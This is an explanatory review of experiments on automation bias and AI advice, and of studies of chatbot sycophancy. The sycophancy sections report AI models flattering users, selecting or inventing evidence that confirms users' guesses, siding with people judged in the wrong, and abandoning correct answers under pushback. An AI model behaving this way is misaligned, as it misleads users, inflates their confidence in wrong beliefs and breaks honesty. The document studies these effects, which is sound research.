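Hospitals use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt hasty judgments, an approach called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

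Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their answer, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's ingredient when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
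| Would like to use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing restored less than half of the accuracy lost because of the advice.

Forcing also made almost no difference to accuracy over all the meals. Since the AI was right for three quarters of them, the figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the meals it got right from about 72% to 67%. People seem to have caught more bad advice but used less good advice. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than a short wait.

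Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. The average ratings support this only weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex and wanted to use them less, but the second difference could be due to chance. Stronger evidence is that participants who liked and trusted a system more did worse when its advice was wrong. But catching the AI's mistakes may also have led people to like and trust it less.

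People who enjoy demanding thinking seemed to gain most from forcing. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of them who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11%, and the share of the others from 3% to 6%. The gains differ by 6 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the difference could be due to chance. Both groups gained a lot on picking the right ingredient alone (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%).

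### Letting the person and the AI decide separately

Someone who decides first can still give in after seeing the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* examines a form of independent aggregation in which nobody sees the AI's answer. A person and an AI each judge the case, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and settles it. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and an AI, but the second person only has to judge disputed cases.

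The researchers simulated this procedure with ten existing data sets, which contained about 41,800 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the AI's advice.

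The procedure was more accurate than advice in all ten data sets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.5 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3). The second person had to settle 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set.

The gain came from how the two approaches resolve disagreements.

| When the first person and the AI disagree | Right after the first person sees the advice | Right when a second person decides |
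|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

In every 100 cases, advice therefore leads to about 18 right decisions on the disputed ones, and a second person leads to about 21. People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right, so their main problem was relying on the advice too little.

Independent aggregation prevents automation bias in each person's judgment, but the AI's mistakes can still affect the final decision. When the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than people with advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people alone. The AI's mistakes tend to fall on cases that people also find hard. Calculating from the reported figures, people working alone were right in about 69% of all cases, but the second person was right in only 47% of the disputes where the AI was wrong.

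Using the AI's answer in every dispute would also have produced 21 right decisions in 100 cases, so on average the procedure was about as accurate as the AI alone, though it did better in some data sets and worse in others. Its advantage over relying on the AI is that at least one person has independently reached every final decision.

Advice works better when people are poor at the task. If people are right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *q*, and all their errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

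*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*qp*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly, with the AI wrong in one and the first person wrong in the other. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, which gives the procedure an accuracy of 69%. People who saw the AI's answer and knew its accuracy did 6 points better than the procedure, because good advice helped them more than a second person who was also guessing would have.

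The researchers made 16 further comparisons between the procedure and people who saw explanations. The procedure did better in 11, about equally well in two and worse in three, all three with the hotel reviews. But in three of the 11, people had seen only an explanation, not the AI's answer. The procedure did 1 to 3 points worse than advice when the second person came from the least accurate third, and 6 to 17 points better when that person came from the most accurate third.

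Some of the gain probably comes from the extra person. The people with advice decided alone, and a second opinion on disputed cases might have helped them too. Comparing the procedure with two people who both see the advice would show how much of the gain comes from independence. People may also behave differently when they know about the procedure. A first reader might take less care if a colleague will settle any dispute, and the colleague would know that every case they receive is contested.

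### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

An organisation that could use either a person or an AI gains from combining them only if the combination does better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two did better alone.

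The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, so they did better together than either did alone. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

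The better of the two is a demanding benchmark, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better. Choosing the higher measured score afterwards also sets the benchmark slightly too high, since luck contributes to that score.

In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone automated their earlier review, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

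The newer estimate of the shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure how the AI performed alone. The team checked the AI agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

### When every correction takes extra work

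In many jobs, people can accept an AI's suggestion with one click but have to do more work to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work in the experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Participants checked ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, and they varied three things at random:

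- Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and the others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus by being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven figures, of which four were wrong.

Participants who had to enter the correct figure made fewer corrections, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but there was no difference in a statistical model that allowed for participants' characteristics.

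Beck and colleagues attribute the drop in corrections to a mental shortcut that makes people accept more errors. But with four wrong figures and three right ones, accuracy could stay level only if under-reliance fell by about a third more than over-reliance rose. If the AI had usually been right, as a useful system would be, the same changes would have improved decisions. Having to find the correct figure may have shown some people that the AI's figure was right. The extra work is more worrying where a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. For such cases, Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's suggestions and another correct them.

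The accuracy of the first three figures made no clear difference to how people treated the rest. This is some evidence that people don't quickly form a lasting impression of an AI, though three figures may be too few to form one. In the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

The bonus made no clear difference either. It was small, and most participants had no chance of winning it. Many may also have lacked the knowledge to do better. Participants caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definitions in the instructions.

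About 1,200 participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, and Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. But suspicion was unusually useful here because more than half of the seven figures were wrong. If sceptics accepted wrong advice and right advice each 10 percentage points less often than enthusiasts, they would be about 1 point more accurate in this experiment, but 8 points less accurate with an AI that was wrong 10% of the time.

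There was also no group without AI suggestions, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes came from following them.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

People sometimes leave an error in place even when checking for it takes almost no effort. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, worth 8 points, so the mark was too harsh, while others saw one, worth 2 points, so it was too lenient. The teachers read that either a colleague or an algorithm had given the mark, and then gave their own.

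The table shows how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark on average. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair mark.

| | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers who saw a harsh mark ended 0.30 points further from the fair mark if they thought the harsh one came from an AI (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50, adjusted for differences between the teachers). Goulas and colleagues describe this as a 22% larger gap. The supposed source made no clear difference for lenient marks.

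Because only the label differed, the 0.30-point difference is good evidence of automation bias. But most of the error also occurred when the mark was attributed to a colleague. An existing mark may have pulled teachers' judgments towards it whatever its source, or teachers may have had their own views about what the work deserved. Some may be unwilling to give any student 2 out of 10. A group that saw no mark would have helped separate these explanations.

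It is less certain that teachers treat harsh and lenient AI marks differently. Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference when they analyse both kinds together. But their separate estimates for harsh and lenient marks differ by 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the estimates are independent, so the finding needs repeating.

They suggest that harshness makes an AI seem competent, which leads teachers to let its mark stand. However, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and lenient versions. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so that choice may have influenced the ratings.

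The AI label had a clear effect only on teachers who were confident with technology. This resembles the result for people who thought well of AI in the emissions experiment, though the differences between groups of teachers are uncertain.

### When people can say "I don't know"

Most experiments on AI advice require an answer, so they can't show whether the advice makes people less willing to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Some participants could see the model's answer and others had no AI. Everyone could decline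 to answer.

In the second experiment, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Across all the groups not paid for accuracy, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. In one experiment, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When people were paid for accuracy, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5.

In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money when they declined to answer.

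| Experiment | Pay for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, pay explained once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, reminders of pay | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Advice always shown, reminders of pay | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
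| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Among the unpaid participants in the middle experiment, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers from about 40% to 88%. About 30 points of this increase came from people declining to answer less often, and about 17 points from a fall in correct answers, which is the usual sign of automation bias. The drop in declining is a separate harm, because without the AI these people would have correctly recognized that they didn't know the answer.

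Unpaid participants with AI did about as well as if they had copied it. Of the 18 recorded AI answers used in the last four experiments, one said a cartoon turtle was green, which the researchers accepted as correct. Another described a white uniform with blue trim, when the accepted answer was "white". Someone who copied the AI would therefore have been right 6% of the time, or 11% if the uniform answer counts.

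### What pay for accuracy changed

Paying for accuracy made people with AI advice more accurate in all three experiments, by 5 to 7 percentage points. In the two experiments with reminders, it also made them decline about 6 percentage points more often. When advice was available on request, paid people asked for it less. In the experiment with reminders, they asked on 4.5 of six questions instead of 5.3. Asking less can't fully explain the gain in accuracy, because pay also doubled accuracy when the advice was always on the screen.

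Even so, paid participants with AI declined far less often and were much less accurate than those without it. Under the payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right. Paid participants with AI had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering seemed worthwhile to them. The rule pays people to act on their beliefs, which doesn't help much if those beliefs are wrong. In the experiment with reminders and optional advice, the payment rule implies an average loss of about 6 cents per question with AI and about half a cent without it.

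Pay may have worked better here than in the emissions experiment because every answer counted and mistakes cost money. The tasks also differed. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so the improvement may come partly from better checking and partly from participants' greater trust in their own memory.

### What advice that is almost always wrong can show

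Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants didn't know it was. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. People used to such systems could reasonably have expected good answers. The researchers decided how often the AI would fail, as with the errors planted in the physicians' advice.

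The experiments show that when an AI gives a wrong answer, most people neither notice nor say "I don't know". They can't show whether having the AI would help or harm people overall, because that depends on how often it is right.

We can make a rough estimate from the results for the paid participants in the experiment with reminders and optional advice. We assume that they would have answered correctly 95% of the time after correct advice, and that they would have responded to wrong advice as they did in the experiment.

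| Benefit over having no AI | How often the AI must be right |
|---|---|
| More right answers | More than 14% of the time |
| Higher earnings under the payment rule | More than 36% of the time |
| Fewer wrong answers | More than 62% of the time |

The last threshold matters most when a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, for example when a doctor who admits uncertainty would order another test. All three thresholds may be too low, because people who have learned that an AI is usually right would probably follow its mistakes even more often.

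The effect of pay is also hard to interpret because the advice was nearly always wrong, so anything that made people warier of it would improve their accuracy. An experiment that mixed right and wrong advice would show whether pay helps people tell them apart or only makes them trust both less.

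## Looking for a rule with a chatbot that agrees

People who consult a chatbot often tell it what they already think, and the chatbot may shape its answer to suit them. This tendency to agree with or flatter the user is called sycophancy. It arises partly because developers train chatbots on people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites tests on medical and mathematical questions in which models were sycophantic 58.2% of the time. In 14.7% of cases, the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user disagreed.

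Agreement from such a chatbot is much weaker evidence that the user is right than agreement from an independent adviser, but the user may not be able to tell the two apart.

### Wason's number task

Batista and Griffiths adapted Wason's 1960 experiment on confirmation bias. As Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Failing to Falsify*, Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The participants proposed other sequences, learned whether each one followed the rule, and announced the rule when they thought they knew it.

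The rule was that the numbers had to increase. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" might try 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, and would hear "yes" both times. To discover the mistake, they had to try a sequence that broke their guess, such as 1-2-3. Six people got the rule right on their first announcement, and 21 found it eventually. The six had tried 1.79 sequences that contradicted their current guess for every one that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for people whose first announcement was wrong.

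But testing cases that fit one's guess is often sensible, as Klayman and Ha argued in 1987. It fails in Wason's task because the guess is narrower than the rule, so every sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule. If the rule had been "even numbers rising by two, all below 20", the same habit would have worked, since 20-22-24 would have produced a "no".

The habit also works well when people are trying to explain something rare. Someone who suspects that a certain mushroom causes a rare illness will usually learn more by checking people who ate it than by checking people who didn't.

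### A chatbot that chooses the examples

Batista and Griffiths show that when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess, even a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can become more certain without getting closer to the truth. The user's only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample of what the real rule allows.

Suppose a user has seen 2-4-6 and thinks the rules "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely. The second rule allows any order and repeats. If the numbers run from 2 to 20, eight sequences fit the first rule and 1,000 fit the second. The chatbot now shows 8-10-12.

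If the chatbot had drawn a sequence at random from those that fit the real rule, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 would be 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. The user should therefore become 99.2% sure of the narrow rule:

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/1,000) = 0.992

But if the user had guessed "rising by two" and the chatbot picked a sequence to match, the chance of getting that sequence was 1 in 8 whichever rule was true. The example is no evidence for either rule, so the user should still be 50% sure of the guess.

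A careful reasoner wouldn't make this mistake in Wason's original task. People chose 8-10-12 themselves, and it fit both rules, so a "yes" couldn't help them decide between the two.

The general argument uses the same reasoning. Let *d*₀ be the first example, *d*₁ the next one, and *p*(*h* | *d*₀) the user's belief in rule *h* after the first. The user's new belief in *h* is

*p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) / Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *k*) *p*(*k* | *d*₀)

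where the sum covers every possible rule *k*. Batista and Griffiths assume that users state each guess as often as they believe it, so a user who thinks a rule 30% likely has a 30% chance of naming it. The chatbot then draws an example from the guess. Its overall chance of showing *d*₁ is

Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *k*) *p*(*k* | *d*₀)

This is the same sum as in the user's calculation. To find the average new belief, we multiply the two expressions and add up over all possible examples. The sums cancel, which leaves

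Σ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

because the chances of all possible examples under one rule add up to 1. On average, users believe each rule exactly as much as before.

Individual users' beliefs change a great deal, however. In the example, half of the users guess the narrow rule and become 99.2% sure of it. The others guess the broad rule, and nearly all of them become certain of that rule after seeing a sequence such as 14-2-8. The average belief in the narrow rule is still 50%, but almost everyone is now convinced of one rule or the other, and half of them are wrong.

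With a fair sample, the evidence would increasingly support the true rule. If the broad rule were true, 992 of the 1,000 possible sequences would immediately rule out the narrow one.

The result that average beliefs don't move depends on how users choose their guess. If every user thought the narrow rule was 60% likely and therefore guessed it, they would all end up more than 99% sure of it. A chatbot that agrees would then push everyone towards the most natural guess, a worse outcome than the one in the proof.

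### Five kinds of chatbot

To test the argument, Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online and made the hidden rule "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then showed them two more sequences, one at a time, and they guessed and rated again after each. The table shows how many had found the rule by the end and how their confidence changed between the first and last rounds.

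| How the chatbot behaved | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Showed even numbers that broke the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Flattered the user, with no instructions on choosing sequences | 11.8% | – |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ran the game without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Participants who used the unmodified chatbot found the rule least often. Those shown random sequences found it five times as often, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). Random sequences may have helped more than sequences chosen to disprove the participant's guess because they could rule out many wrong ideas at once. For example, a sequence chosen to disprove "rising by two", such as 2-8-14, might still fit another wrong idea, "evenly spaced even numbers".

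Most people who saw random sequences didn't find the rule, but they learned that their first guess was probably wrong. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in those who saw confirming sequences and fell by 15.8 points in those who saw disconfirming ones.

The evidence that confirming examples stop people from finding the rule is weaker. Batista and Griffiths had planned to compare confirming with disconfirming sequences, but the difference they found, 5.7 points, could easily be chance (p = .143). People who used the unmodified chatbot did significantly worse than those who used the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test (p = .043).

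Dropout also differed between the groups. A final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of people who saw random sequences and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones. Baffled people may have been more likely to leave. Dropout can't explain the largest differences, though. Even if a sixth of the random-sequence group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

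Batista and Griffiths conclude that the unmodified chatbot behaved like one instructed to confirm people's guesses. They found the two "statistically equivalent", but they counted success rates up to 11.9 percentage points apart as equivalent, such as 5.9% and 17%.

Similar results also don't show that the unmodified chatbot was responding to people's guesses. It may have shown everyone sequences such as 8-10-12 simply because they look like 2-4-6. Jhaveri and colleagues found that language models solving this kind of puzzle themselves, without a user, often test sequences that fit their own guess. Showing some participants the sequences the chatbot chose for someone else would test whether the guess mattered.

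The task is also artificial. People had no stake in the rule, saw only three sequences and couldn't look for evidence elsewhere. Batista and Griffiths note that beliefs about politics or personal life may be harder to shift, or chatbots may be even more agreeable about them.

### Whether this is the user's confirmation bias

Batista and Griffiths's explanation doesn't require the user to have confirmation bias. In their experiment, the chatbot chose the sequences, so participants weren't seeking out support for their guess. Nor did they ignore contrary evidence, since their confidence fell sharply when random sequences contradicted them. The 9.5-point rise in confidence doesn't show that they gave agreement too much weight, because an unbiased person who took the sequences for a fair sample could have become much surer.

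On this account, their mistake was trusting how the chatbot chose its examples. That is closer to automation bias than to confirmation bias, though people might trust a human partner just as much. Confirmation bias could still contribute if people are less likely to ask where an example came from when they like what it shows. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the chatbot would pick sequences to fit their guess. Unbiased people would then gain no confidence from those sequences.

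Knowing about sycophancy in general may not protect users from it. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated ideal reasoners who each discussed a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round, the reasoner stated an opinion and the chatbot reported one of two pieces of evidence, sometimes choosing or inventing whatever best supported that opinion. The researchers counted how often reasoners became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

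When the chatbot always behaved this way and could invent evidence, half of the users who trusted it ended up in that state. Limiting the chatbot to true facts helped, but it could still mislead people by choosing which facts to report. Users who knew it might be sycophantic reached that state much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot. For these users, true but selected facts were more dangerous than invented evidence, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

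However, if these informed users start out undecided and have an accurate idea of how chatbots vary, a standard result in probability implies that at most about one conversation in 99 can make them 99% sure of the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues stress that even a small increase in such errors matters when a billion people use chatbots. Their simulated users also had no other source of evidence, unlike most real users.

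### Politics and personal conflicts

Experiments on more familiar subjects also suggest that the choice of evidence matters more than flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in the first experiment talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their views, told to challenge them, or given neither instruction. A control group talked about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration and health care with GPT-5.

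Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while challenging ones did the opposite. People considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. The third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of one-sided facts and validation. The facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits Batista and Griffiths's account, in which selected examples mislead people even without flattery.

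Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal conflicts. They first gave 11 AI models 2,000 online forum posts in which forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

In two experiments, participants then imagined themselves in such a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with approval than with disapproval.

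| Experiment | Participants | In the right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also wrote to the other person in the conflict. They apologised or admitted fault in 50% of these messages after approval and 75% after disapproval.

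The label didn't significantly change how much the reply influenced people, although they trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on people deferring to machines in particular.

All three experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much approval alone changed people's minds. Much of the difference may have come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval. A group that received no reply would have provided a baseline.

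### Agreeable advice that narrowed disagreements

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include decisions made without AI, and its results are more reassuring. Each of the 1,510 American participants did ten tasks from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill or sharing $3 with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot before some decisions and with one instructed to be more sycophantic before others, and made the rest without AI.

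The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected people to move further apart.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, which favoured supporting arguments by 59 points, people no longer clearly moved closer together, but they also didn't move significantly further apart than without a chat.

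Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something useful from the advice and adjusted for its slant. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments still went against the person's leaning, whereas a chatbot that shows only confirming sequences gives people no evidence that a wrong guess is wrong. On tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations.

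But if a chatbot hints at the same number to everyone, automation bias can also make their answers converge, whether or not the number is good. The gain in accuracy suggests that the advice helped on average where there was a right answer, but it can't show whether people made better decisions about how much to share with a stranger.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the political experiments. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard chatbots tested by Rathje and colleagues had no effect on political attitudes, and only those instructed to agree or disagree sometimes did. An ordinary chatbot may therefore be less dangerous than an extremely agreeable one, but its agreement may still do harm. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' mistaken beliefs than a highly sycophantic one did.

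The experiments also have conflicting results on whether people want more sycophancy. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the approving AI, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Perhaps people prefer approval to criticism but don't want more approval than ordinary chatbots already give.

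### A patient who has already chosen a diagnosis

A user's belief can also make the AI's answer worse. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated this with 1,273 questions based on the American medical licensing exam. One language model played the patient and answered a second model's questions over three rounds. The second model then chose one of four answers.

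In one version, the patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient insisted on a wrong answer that the researchers had chosen because it was plausible. The patient emphasised the details that supported this answer and played down the others, but left none out.

| Model | Correct with neutral patient | Correct with biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
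| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% |

All six models did worse with the biased patient, and the two strongest declined the least. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current ones.

For every model, more than a third of the wrong answers matched the diagnosis the patient preferred. This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because there were only three wrong options and the researchers had picked the most plausible one as the patient's preference. The drop in accuracy is stronger evidence that the patient's account misled the models, but they may have either deferred to the patient's opinion or reasoned sensibly from a slanted description of the symptoms. Testing them with a patient who states the wrong diagnosis but describes the symptoms neutrally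 would help to separate these explanations.

Telling the models to watch for bias, consider everything relevant or separate facts from opinions helped little. Having a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, read the conversation and make the diagnosis raised accuracy much more, by about 10 to 39 points for most models. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to separating the conversation from the diagnosis, but o1-mini may simply have been better at diagnosis. Giving the conversation to a fresh copy of the original model would test whether separation alone helps.

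No real patients took part, so the simulation can't show whether people would believe the answers. If they did, the AI's agreement could make them more confident in a diagnosis they had suggested to it themselves.

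## Data analysts whose AI agent leaned one way at random

Some professional choices have no single right answer. An analyst measuring farm productivity could reasonably use crop per hectare or crop per dollar spent. If an AI recommends one of these, the advice isn't wrong, so following it doesn't count as over-reliance. But the analyst's choice may still depend on which option the AI happened to recommend.

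Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in a randomised trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*. In the trial, 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) analysed a data set with a coding agent. For each of five decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know about the coin flips.

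### Measuring influence without a right answer

Assigning the agent's version by coin flip gives the two groups a similar mix of analysts. If 70% of analysts would choose crop per hectare on their own and the agent has no influence, 70% will choose it in both groups. They will then agree with the agent 70% of the time in the group whose agent favors crop per hectare and 30% of the time in the other, which averages 50%. The average would be the same however popular the option was, so a higher average is a sign of influence.

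| Share choosing crop per hectare (invented figures) | Agent favours crop per hectare | Agent favours crop per dollar | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent has no influence | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Agent has a strong influence | 95% | 23% | 72 points |

In the bottom row, analysts go with the agent 95% of the time in one group and 77% in the other, or 86% on average. Herdagdelen and colleagues found the same average for the four analytical choices in their trial. If people go with the agent an average share *f* of the time, the two groups' rates of choosing a given option differ by 2*f* − 1, which here is 72 percentage points. About 72 of every 100 choices would therefore have been different if the coin had landed the other way, unless some participants chose an option just to defy the agent.

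### An advisory service for farms

Sixty-five percent of the participants had a postgraduate degree or at least six years in the field, and all of the participants had passed a test on causal inference, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The participants worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service or close it. It considered the service worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. Participants had to make four choices about the analysis:

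- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs
- whether to compare how much farms changed after joining with how much other farms changed (difference-in-differences), or to compare the two kinds of farm directly and adjust for other differences
- whether to estimate the effect on the farms that joined or on the whole membership
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produce more

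The analysts then recommended extending the service, closing it or, as a compromise, trying it for another year. Each analytical choice could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, easily enough to move it from one side of the board's threshold to the other.

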